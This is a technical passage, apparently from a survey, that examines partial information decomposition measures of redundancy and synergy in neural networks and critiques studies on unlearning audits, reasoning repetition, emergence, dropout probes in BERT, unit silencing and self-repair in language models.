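The choice of measure matters most when the limits on redundancy are far apart. For the original BERT, the published estimates of these limits are 2.1 and 2.2 nats, so the choice of measure hardly affects that result, which depends much more on the estimator.

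### Axioms that conflict

No measure can have every property that researchers want. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that when a layer has three or more parts, no measure can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every share non-negative.

The conflict appears when the target consists of all three parts of the earlier layer, B, C and B xor C, which together carry 2 bits. Any two parts determine the target, so the target is just that pair with its values relabeled. Any two parts are also independent, so the identity axiom makes the redundancy between them zero. By monotonicity, the redundancy among all three is zero too.

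Next, we compare Z1 with the pair (Z2, Z3). Together they again determine the target, so the identity axiom sets their redundancy equal to their mutual information, which is 1 bit because Z2 and Z3 determine Z1. We can therefore get this 1-bit share either from Z1 alone or from the other two together. The same argument gives a 1-bit share for Z2 and another for Z3. These three shares add up to 3 bits in a layer that carries only 2, so some other share must be negative.

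Bertschinger's measure satisfies the identity axiom and gives no negative shares for two parts. This theorem shows that no extension of it to three parts within Williams and Beer's framework can keep both properties.

Another conflict is that redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed, although we might expect it to stay the same or rise. The pair (A, B) is a more detailed target than A AND B because it determines the AND, but Bertschinger's redundancy is 0.31 bits for the AND and zero for the pair. The same kind of drop occurs with any measure that gives zero for the pair and a positive value for the AND.

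I_min has the same problem, as Bertschinger and co-authors pointed out. Suppose that Z1 copies a fair bit and Z2 is random in half of the examples, and the roles are swapped in the other half. Each part agrees with the bit three-quarters of the time, and I_min is 0.19 bits. If the target also records which half an example belongs to, then for each target value one of the parts gives no information, and I_min falls to zero. Adding detail to the target never lowers the minimum measure, because it can't reduce either part's mutual information with the target. However, the minimum measure fails the identity axiom.

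Liardi and colleagues checked every known property against every major measure, and filled the gaps in the literature with proofs or counterexamples. They also collected the known theorems about which properties imply or exclude one another, added new ones, and put them into an automatic theorem prover that can test whether a set of properties is consistent. Researchers can use these results to choose a measure by its properties, but the results don't determine which measure to use.

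Some measures, such as shared exclusions, allow negative shares. For an exclusive-or of two fair bits, shared exclusions gives a redundancy of −0.58 bits. Supporters of such measures interpret a negative share as misinformation, meaning that an observation made the true value look less likely. That interpretation is reasonable for a single observation, but allowing negative shares removes the guarantee that a positive R implies at least that much redundancy.

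### More parts and more estimates

Ehrlich and colleagues note that the number of shares rises from 166 for four parts to 7,579 for five and over 7.8 million for six. Five parts have only 31 mutual informations, one for each group of parts, so the other constraints needed to determine the shares must come from the definition of redundancy. Many shares are also hard to describe, such as the information we can get either from Z3 alone or from Z1 and Z2 together, but in no other way.

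Estimation also gets harder. A full decomposition for five units with eight levels each requires the joint distribution of the target and the units' 32,768 possible states. With ten classes, that is 327,680 combinations, several times the number of training images in MNIST.

Even with two parts, errors in several estimates affect each share. Under the minimum measure, synergy is the whole layer's information minus the more informative part's, so overestimating the whole layer's information raises synergy by the same amount. In an earlier example, two units were unrelated to the target, but counting on 1,000 examples gave 0.03 nats for each and 0.28 nats for the pair. From these estimates, the minimum measure gives 0.03 nats of redundancy and 0.25 nats of synergy, although both true values are zero.

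Ehrlich and colleagues tried two ways of handling wider layers. One was to choose five units at random. This gives no bound on the result for the whole layer, because information that seems to require two of the chosen units may be available from a single unit outside the sample, and interactions among more than five units don't appear. The other was to merge units into groups and treat each group as one part, which gives bounds on the quantity they wanted to measure.

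### Small image classifiers

Representational complexity is the average number of units we need to observe together to get a piece of information about the class. For each piece, we count the units in the smallest group that provides it. The complexity of a layer ranges from 1, if single units provide all the information, to its number of units, if no information is available without observing all of them. If we treat groups of d units as single parts, the true complexity lies between the measured value and d times that value.

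Ehrlich and colleagues trained seven-layer networks on MNIST digits, with three successive hidden layers of five units each. They measured redundancy with shared exclusions, using the digit as the target and single units with eight activation levels as the parts. They computed the probabilities by counting over the training set. Over 20 runs, the networks averaged 99.9% accuracy on training images and 95.1% on test images. Complexity fell during training and from each of the three layers to the next. In ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, complexity fell similarly in the last small layers, to values close to 1.

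The complexity of a given layer depends on the definition of redundancy. With two parts, it equals 1 plus the fraction of the information that is synergistic. For the two independent bits, the complexity is 1.5 under I_min or the minimum measure, 1.21 under shared exclusions, and 1 under Bertschinger's measure.

A trend across layers is more robust than a level, because changing the definition could shift all the layers by similar amounts, though it might not. Ehrlich and colleagues compared their results with those from a measure by Reing and co-authors, which uses only ordinary entropies and measures how much uncertainty about the class falls, on average, with each additional unit. By that measure, complexity fell only early in training, and its values in the three layers did not follow the order of the layers. Ehrlich and colleagues consider their own measure better founded because the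 alternative is not a PID, but their claim that information becomes simpler from layer to layer depends on that judgement. The average degree of redundancy, which needs no definition of the shares, supports part of that claim. In a similar network, it was lower in the first of three five-unit layers than in the two deeper ones.

### An audit of unlearning

More recent studies apply PID to language models, though not always to parts of one layer. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used it to test unlearning, changing a trained model so that it no longer retains certain training data. Their target was whether a text belonged to the data the model was supposed to forget. The two parts were the final hidden layer's activations for the same text before and after unlearning. They counted information unique to the original model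 as unlearned and redundant information as residual.

They estimated redundancy by training two logistic probes, one on each version of the model, to predict the target while making the same predictions. The estimate is the target's entropy minus the probes' average cross-entropy. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a dataset about 200 fictitious authors. Forget quality is a standard score for how closely the model's behaviour matches that of a model trained without the data. The last column is the sum of the two shares.

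| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A model retrained from scratch without the data had only 0.002 bits of residual information. SimNPO and RMU had almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO left nearly twice as much residual information. Residual information also correlated with the success of attacks that try to recover the forgotten data. For Llama, its correlations with the success of two kinds of attack were 0.60 and 0.45, compared with 0.41 and 0.24 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

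The published shares are inconsistent with a single decomposition. By the decomposition's equations, the unlearned and residual shares add up to the information in the original model. No unlearning method changes the original model, so the sum should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The sums for the Gemma and Qwen models vary by similar amounts. The ranking by residual information may well still hold.

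Another definition could also change the residual values considerably, because requiring two probes to agree is a strict test. With the two noisy copies of a fair bit, all four combinations of values occur, so two probes that always agree must make the same prediction for every input, and the redundancy is zero. The other measures gave 0.53 bits. In practice, Goel and colleagues penalise disagreement instead of forbidding it, so the estimate also depends on the size of the penalty.

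If the model holds less information after unlearning than before, the minimum measure would count everything that remains as residual. That may be closer to what a privacy audit needs, because an attacker has only the unlearned model, and it doesn't matter to them whether the original model held the information in the same form. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a high value is a clear warning that information remains, but a value near zero doesn't prove that it is gone.

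### Repetition in language-model reasoning

Halder and colleagues asked when a language model's written reasoning repeats itself. The target was the final answer, and the two parts were the current step and all the steps before it. These are pieces of text, not activations of the model that wrote them. For each problem, another model generated up to 50 variants with different numbers but the same steps. The researchers turned each piece of text into a vector with a small encoder, sorted the vectors into ten groups with a clustering algorithm, and computed Bertschinger's measure from the counts.

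They call a step repetitive if

redundant − η × max { unique to the current step, synergistic }

is positive, where η is a weight of at least 1. On PRMBench, a dataset with human-checkable labels for redundant steps, this index identified them with 61.9% accuracy, against 51.6% for the similarity of the vectors and 48.4% for a measure of information gain. The number of repetitive steps also rose with the length of the reasoning, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 on a set of school mathematics problems. Part of that relationship is likely to be automatic, since longer reasoning usually has more steps to count.

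Fifty variants are few for this method, because ten clusters for each of the three variables give 1,000 combinations. The counts therefore probably overstate the information. The researchers used 1,000 variants for three worked problems. For one of these, they published all four shares with different numbers of clusters, so we can recalculate the index with the minimum measure. The table uses their weight of 1.25.

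| Step | Clusters | Index, Bertschinger's measure | Index, minimum measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −0.53 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 20 | −0.33 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

With ten clusters, every definition classifies steps 5 and 6 as repetitive and step 4 as not repetitive. With 20 clusters, Bertschinger's measure classifies only step 6 as repetitive, while the minimum measure classifies all three steps that way. Two of the values are very close to zero, so they are weak evidence. But the model first reaches the final answer in step 4, so a definition that classifies this step as repetitive plainly leaves something out. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to the encoder and the clustering. The classification of individual steps can also depend on the definition of redundancy.

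### Claims of emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to use PID much more widely. They argue that people who call an AI system's behaviour emergent usually have no precise criterion, so nobody can compare their claims or properly dispute them. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. The parts could be attention heads (components of a transformer that move information between words), separate AI agents, or a person and an AI working together.

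One of their examples is a 2026 study by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and co-authors, who analysed pairs of attention heads in several language models. They measured the size of each head's output word by word, and the target was the pair's later activity, not a property of the text. Using the minimum measure, they found more synergy in the middle layers and more redundancy in the early and late ones. Randomly initialised networks did not show this pattern.

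Riedl and Rosas warn that the minimum measure, the standard choice for Gaussian variables, in general gives only an upper limit on redundancy and can be positive for uncorrelated parts. This matters for emergence because redundancy minus synergy always equals R, so a measure that overstates redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount.

One proposed test for emergence takes the current states of two agents as the parts and their joint future state as the target, and treats positive synergy as evidence of emergence. Suppose the two agents never interact, and each repeats its own random bit. The target is then a copy of two independent bits, for which the minimum measure gives 1 bit of synergy. Without further checks, the test would wrongly count this synergy as evidence of emergence.

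Riedl's experiment applied this test to groups of ten language-model agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden total. One of its several safeguards, a comparison that accounts for agents repeating their own behaviour, may catch this case. Riedl also repeated the analysis with I_min, but this is a weaker check than it sounds because I_min and the minimum measure give the same seemingly wrong answer for two independent bits. Bertschinger's measure would be a more demanding test.

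If one part alone carries almost no information about the outcome, the minimum measure is close to zero, and so is every measure it bounds from above. Riedl and Rosas apply this argument to questions that an AI could not answer alone but that people answered better with its help.

They also describe a test that doesn't require choosing a definition. It measures how well the present value of a summary of the whole system, such as a group's total error, predicts the summary's future value. It then subtracts the information that each part separately gives about that future value. The summary can't contain more information than the parts together, so a positive result means that R is negative. If no share is negative, there must then be synergy, whichever measure we use. The test misses synergy when there is at least as much redundancy.

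## Whether the network can do without the redundant part

A positive excess R, even an exact one, describes what an observer could work out about the target from a layer's activations. It does not show what later layers do with those activations, or what happens if part of the layer is lost. Engineers usually use "redundancy" in a stronger sense, in which an aircraft with two engines is redundant only if it can fly on one. The equivalent for a network is functional redundancy, the ability to keep its performance when a part is removed or altered.

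### Three separate claims

Suppose a layer has two parts, Z1 and Z2, and we want to know which of these claims is true:

1. Z1 and Z2 each predict S.
2. The later layers read S from both parts.
3. The network still works if we remove either part.

Two parts of a network's activations can carry the same information about a property even when the network needs one of them. Let S be a fair bit that the network has to output, and let Z1 and Z2 both be copies of S. The redundancy R is then 1 bit, the maximum for this target. If the later layers multiply Z2 by a weight of zero, the output depends on Z1 alone. Removing Z2 doesn't change the output, but removing Z1 reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

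Now suppose the later layers use both copies. Each copy is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if Z1 + Z2 exceeds 1.2. The sum is always 0 or 2, so the network is always right. The table shows what happens if we replace Z2 with a value that does not depend on the input.

| Replacement for Z2 | Sum when S is 0 | Sum when S is 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Its average, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
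| Its value on another example chosen at random | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 75% |

Z1 still determines S in every row, but the network may not be able to use it. Amjad and colleagues note that when two units have identical outputs, one can replace the other if we adjust the outgoing weights. In this example, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would restore full accuracy even with Z2 set to 0.

The reverse inferences fail too. If S is the exclusive-or of Z1 and Z2, the later layers have to read both parts, although neither predicts S alone. A network can also keep working after a part is removed even if its normal activations have no redundancy. Suppose Z1 is 1 or −1 depending on S, and Z2 is the output of a component that runs slightly later. This component outputs 0 while Z1 is active, but if Z1 is removed, it reads S from an earlier layer and outputs that instead. In the intact network Z2 is always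 0, so it carries no information about S and R is zero, yet the network still works without Z1.

### Why a causal test can miss a property

Part of the activations can predict S without the network using it, which matters for the experiments in which Tucker and colleagues changed BERT's activations step by step until a probe predicted a different parse. If the probe uses one copy of the parse and the later layers use another, the output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network does not use the parse.

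A linear probe shows how this can happen. Let the two copies, Z1 and Z2, both equal 1 or both equal −1, and let the probe predict their shared value as w1 Z1 + w2 Z2. The prediction is exactly right whenever w1 + w2 = 1, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit the training data equally well. Every example changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), which uses both copies equally, but training from (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), which ignores Z1.

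Tucker and colleagues' solution was to add dropout, which sets a random selection of the probe's inputs to zero at each training step. Suppose we drop each input with probability p and multiply the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. The linear probe's average squared error is then

(1 − w1 − w2)² + [p/(1 − p)] (w1² + w2²).

For a given total weight, the last term is smallest when the two weights are equal, so training spreads the weight over both copies. The researchers turn off dropout before using the probe to alter activations.

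The argument for training a probe with dropout is that a probe which uses every activation informative about syntax must include the activations the network uses. This holds when the redundant activations are copies of each other, but it is less certain when the information is encoded in other ways. For example, dropout discourages a probe from relying on an exclusive-or of two activations, because losing either one destroys the information. The probe may also give little weight to a unit with a small range, even if the network depends on it.

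### The interventions on BERT and on agents

In 2021, Tucker and co-authors found that altering the parse changed the output of the original BERT but not of a version trained to answer questions. In 2022, they repeated the experiment with dropout probes, using ambiguous inputs such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The correct answer depends on how the reader groups the words.

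Alterations made with dropout probes did change the question-answering model's predictions. In one set of sentences, altering the second layer with ordinary probes shifted predictions between parses by at most 2%, while using probes with a dropout rate of 0.5 shifted them by roughly 20%. With probes for parse depth, every positive dropout rate produced larger effects than no dropout in all three sets of sentences. Dropout also made depth probes effective on the original BERT, where ordinary ones had almost no effect.

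In two inference models, no probe at any dropout rate shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. Yet the estimated R for parse depth was close to its maximum both in the inference model that Tucker and colleagues measured and in the question-answering model. If those estimates are roughly right, similar redundancy accompanied a clear effect in the question-answering model but not in the inference model.

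The negative result is also hard to interpret, because both models gave the same answer to every test question, whatever the parse. Tucker and colleagues also supplied the correct parse for 486 other inputs. One model already scored 99% on these, so it could hardly improve. The other scored 50% and did not improve either, which is better evidence that it doesn't use the parse.

Besides redundancy, longer training is a possible explanation for the success of dropout probes, because it helped even without dropout. Ordinary distance probes, which predict how far apart two words are in the parse tree, had a larger effect after up to 100 passes through the data than after 30, the limit in the earlier study. Dropout made the probes less accurate at parsing, so better parsing does not explain their success.

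Alternatively, the changes made with dropout probes may have been larger. The researchers stopped changing the activations when the probe's loss reached a chosen level, so the size of the change could vary. In the two-copy example, reversing the prediction of the probe with weights (0, 1) requires a change of length 2. With weights (0.5, 0.5), both copies have to change, and the length is 2.83. A larger change might affect the output more whether or not it alters a second copy. Comparing changes of equal length, including some in random directions, would help separate these explanations.

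The agent study gives mixed evidence. Tucker and colleagues hid nearby cars from one agent in a driving simulation, and only 86% of trials ended without a collision. When they used a probe to correct the agent's activations, the median rose above 99%, with no significant difference between dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. They had measured a positive R in this network, so redundancy evidently did not stop probes without dropout from working. However, dropout had no room to improve on those probes, because the success rate was also 99% when no cars were hidden.

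In the grid game, small dropout rates sometimes worked worse than no dropout, while rates above 0.5 worked better. Tucker and colleagues call this surprising, and the two-copy theory doesn't predict it. I think redundancy probably contributed to the improvement in BERT, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

### Silencing units in a small classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether measures of information predict the damage from removing a unit. They used their ten digit-recognition networks, which had three layers of five units and eight activation levels, and were 95.5% accurate on 60,000 test images.

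The average degree of redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first pass through the data. It then settled in the first layer, while in the two deeper layers it dipped before rising to higher final values. Which of the two deeper layers had the higher average varied between runs. The average degree of vulnerability fell during training in every layer and every run, and remained highest in the first layer.

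The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero in the trained networks, without changing any weights, and recorded the loss of test accuracy. They compared this loss with the unit's own contribution to vulnerability, which is the share of the layer's information that disappears with it:

vᵢ = I(Zᵢ;S | all other units) / I(Z;S).

Across all 150 units, the rank correlation between vulnerability and lost accuracy was 0.72. The table compares vulnerability with other common measures of a unit's importance in each layer.

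| Measure of importance | Correlation, first layer | Correlation, second layer | Correlation, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the activation (Taylor saliency) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

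Only vulnerability had a statistically significant correlation in all three layers. Taylor saliency, which engineers often use to decide which units to prune, had no significant correlation in two of the layers.

Gutknecht and colleagues also trained networks with dropout in one of the five-unit layers, setting one randomly chosen unit in that layer to zero for each training example. This reduced the layer's vulnerability by about two orders of magnitude and left the accuracy of the intact network almost unchanged. Silencing a unit reduced accuracy by an average of 2.8 to 16.9% in the ordinary networks, but by less than 0.3% in the dropout-trained layers.

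The average degree of redundancy barely reflected this change, rising only moderately and only in the first layer. R depends on the same average, so it would have been a poor predictor of how well these networks perform after losing a unit.

However, dropout both changed how the layer spreads its information and trained the later weights on inputs with one unit set to zero, the same damage the researchers then tested. To separate these effects, one could set one unit to zero in an ordinary network and retrain only the later layers. The layer's information would stay the same, so any improvement would come from how the later layers use it.

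### A minimum for the damage

There is a theoretical reason to expect vulnerability to predict damage. If we silence unit i, the later layers can receive no more information about S than the other units hold. The remaining uncertainty about S therefore rises from H(S|Z) to H(S|Z) + vᵢ I(Z;S). By Fano's inequality, the network's error rate e then satisfies

h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(S|Z) + vᵢ I(Z;S),

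with M classes and h(e) defined as before. The left-hand side increases with e until e reaches the error rate of random guessing, so a higher vulnerability implies a higher minimum error rate.

For example, suppose an intact layer determines which of ten equally common digits an image shows, so I(Z;S) is 3.32 bits. If a tenth of this information depends on one unit, silencing that unit raises the uncertainty about the digit from zero to 0.33 bits, and the error rate must be at least 3.5%. Neither retraining the later layers nor choosing a different replacement value for the unit can lower this minimum, as long as the value doesn't depend on the input.

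The actual damage can be much greater than the minimum. When we replaced Z2 in the threshold network, Z1 still determined S, so the vulnerability of Z2 and the minimum error rate were both zero. But accuracy fell by 50 points with one replacement and 25 with another, because the threshold stayed fixed at a value suited to two working copies. Replacing Z2 with the average did not reduce accuracy.

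Gutknecht and colleagues express this exactly for cross-entropy. The increase after silencing a unit is

vᵢ I(Z;S) + (divergence after − divergence before),

where the divergence is the same quantity that separates a probe's cross-entropy from the true remaining uncertainty. If the threshold network gives its answer a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.15 bits when intact and 1.74 bits with Z2 set to 0. The whole increase comes from the divergence, and retraining could remove it.

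A network with high vulnerability therefore cannot be robust, but one with low vulnerability may or may not be. The theorem does not guarantee the correlation of 0.72, so that correlation is evidence about how these networks use their information.

The argument also assumes that the layer is the only route to the output. In BERT, later layers can draw on the vectors of other words, so they may recover a word's parse depth even if we remove all information about that depth from the word's own vector.

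Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia raised the problem of frozen weights in an earlier study, *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw and colleagues, 2022). Silencing units gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, so accuracy may fall because the inputs are unfamiliar rather than because the units are important. Clauw and colleagues therefore selected groups of units from small MNIST networks and retrained only those. Groups chosen for their synergy lost less accuracy than groups chosen at random or by the information in single units. However, retraining tests whether the chosen units are enough to relearn the task, not whether the existing network can do without the others.

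Amjad and colleagues silenced more and more units in trained networks, without retraining them. In one layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, they had to silence about 250 of the most informative units before the network lost all ability to classify, but 100 of those units were enough for it to perform as well as it did intact. This is direct evidence of functional redundancy, even though the researchers measured information only in single units.

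The two studies disagree about where redundancy lies. Amjad and colleagues suggested that it increases with depth, while Clauw and colleagues found mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly synergy in the last. Part of the disagreement may come from Clauw and colleagues' measure, which treats the class label as one more variable alongside the units and so also counts relationships between units that have nothing to do with the class.

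### Compensation in language models

In transformers, later components often compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, which is called self-repair. The standard example is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three attention heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names' scores by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

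These backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in how much removing it alone changes the output, and in how sensitive the output is to it. Their method measures how much more removing each head affects the output once the three main heads are gone. It ranks a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. When the researchers removed the main heads but held the selected backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, so the backups do contribute to the repair.

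Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which appear to compensate for the loss of the main signal were already opposing it before anyone removed it. These components are therefore not necessarily spare copies that switch on only when the signal is removed.

Suppose the main component adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. A later head adds 1 from another source but also subtracts a third of whatever the main component adds. In the intact model, the head contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so it looks irrelevant. If we remove the main component, the head contributes 1, and the total falls from 3 to 1. If we also hold the head at its normal output of 0, the total falls to 0. Gong and colleagues' experiment could therefore give the same result for either kind of head.

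Gradually weakening the main component can distinguish a spare that switches on from the head in the example. The spare stays at 0 until some point and then rises, while the head follows a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tried this with neurons and other small components in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement.

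Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable straight-line response, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two intermediate ones, with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also had a straight-line response, and all seven opposed the signal.

Two components can have a positive R without supporting each other. A component that opposes the main signal has to track it, so both may predict the answer even though they push the output in opposite directions. Removing the opposing component alone would make the correct answer more likely.

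Other evidence suggests that more than one mechanism is involved. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied retrieval heads, which copy relevant words from earlier in the text, in the small model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten of these heads one at a time, the response of the backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. The researchers then restored the retrieval heads and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. Suppression still weakened, but the backup heads did not respond as they had to full removal. If both effects occurred only because the later heads no longer had a direct input to oppose, we would expect both to appear here too.

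All these experiments measure contributions to the output, so they are evidence about what the network uses. They show that language models can keep part of a behaviour after losing the components that normally produce it, but not that those components and their backups held the same information beforehand. A dormant head may carry none of that information in the intact model, like Z2 in the example where it becomes active only when Z1 is inactive.

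### Removing directions repeatedly

Another approach removes information instead of components. Researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses from every activation vector, and train a new probe on what remains. If w is the probe's weight vector, each activation vector z becomes

z′ = z − [(z·w)/(w·w)] w.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses one round of this procedure to test whether a language model represents each type of harmful request along a single direction. If a second probe succeeds, removing the first direction left some usable information behind. The number of successful rounds depends on the probe, so it should not be read as the number of copies of the property.

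In the earlier layer with two identical copies, z is (S, S). Removing the direction of a probe with weights (0, 1) removes only Z2, so a second probe can still read S from Z1. Removing the direction of a probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) removes both copies and leaves nothing to read, even though the layer and its R are the same in both cases.

A second probe can succeed even when there is no redundancy. Let S be 1 or −1, let Z2 be random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let Z1 be S + Z2. Z2 alone carries no information about S, and Z1 alone carries about half a bit, but Z1 − Z2 is exactly S. R is therefore about −0.5 bits. The best linear probe has weights (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves the average of Z1 and Z2, from which a second probe can still guess S correctly 69% of the time, because the removal did not account for the correlation between the units.

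*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) explains how two standard methods differ on this point. Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) uses the plain subtraction above. Least-squares concept erasure (Belrose et al., 2023) first adjusts for the correlations between activations. In the noise example, a second linear probe would then recover nothing, although a non-linear probe might still recover information in other cases.

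Removing the property completely from one layer would not show whether the network uses it, because later layers may rebuild it from other words or from connections that skip the layer. The 2026 risk-taking study therefore includes a version that subtracts the chosen directions at every layer and word position, recalculating them for each layer because they change from one layer to the next. If the behaviour changes, the network probably depended on something in those directions, but it could be another property that shares them. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may still be using a non-linear code that linear probes cannot detect.
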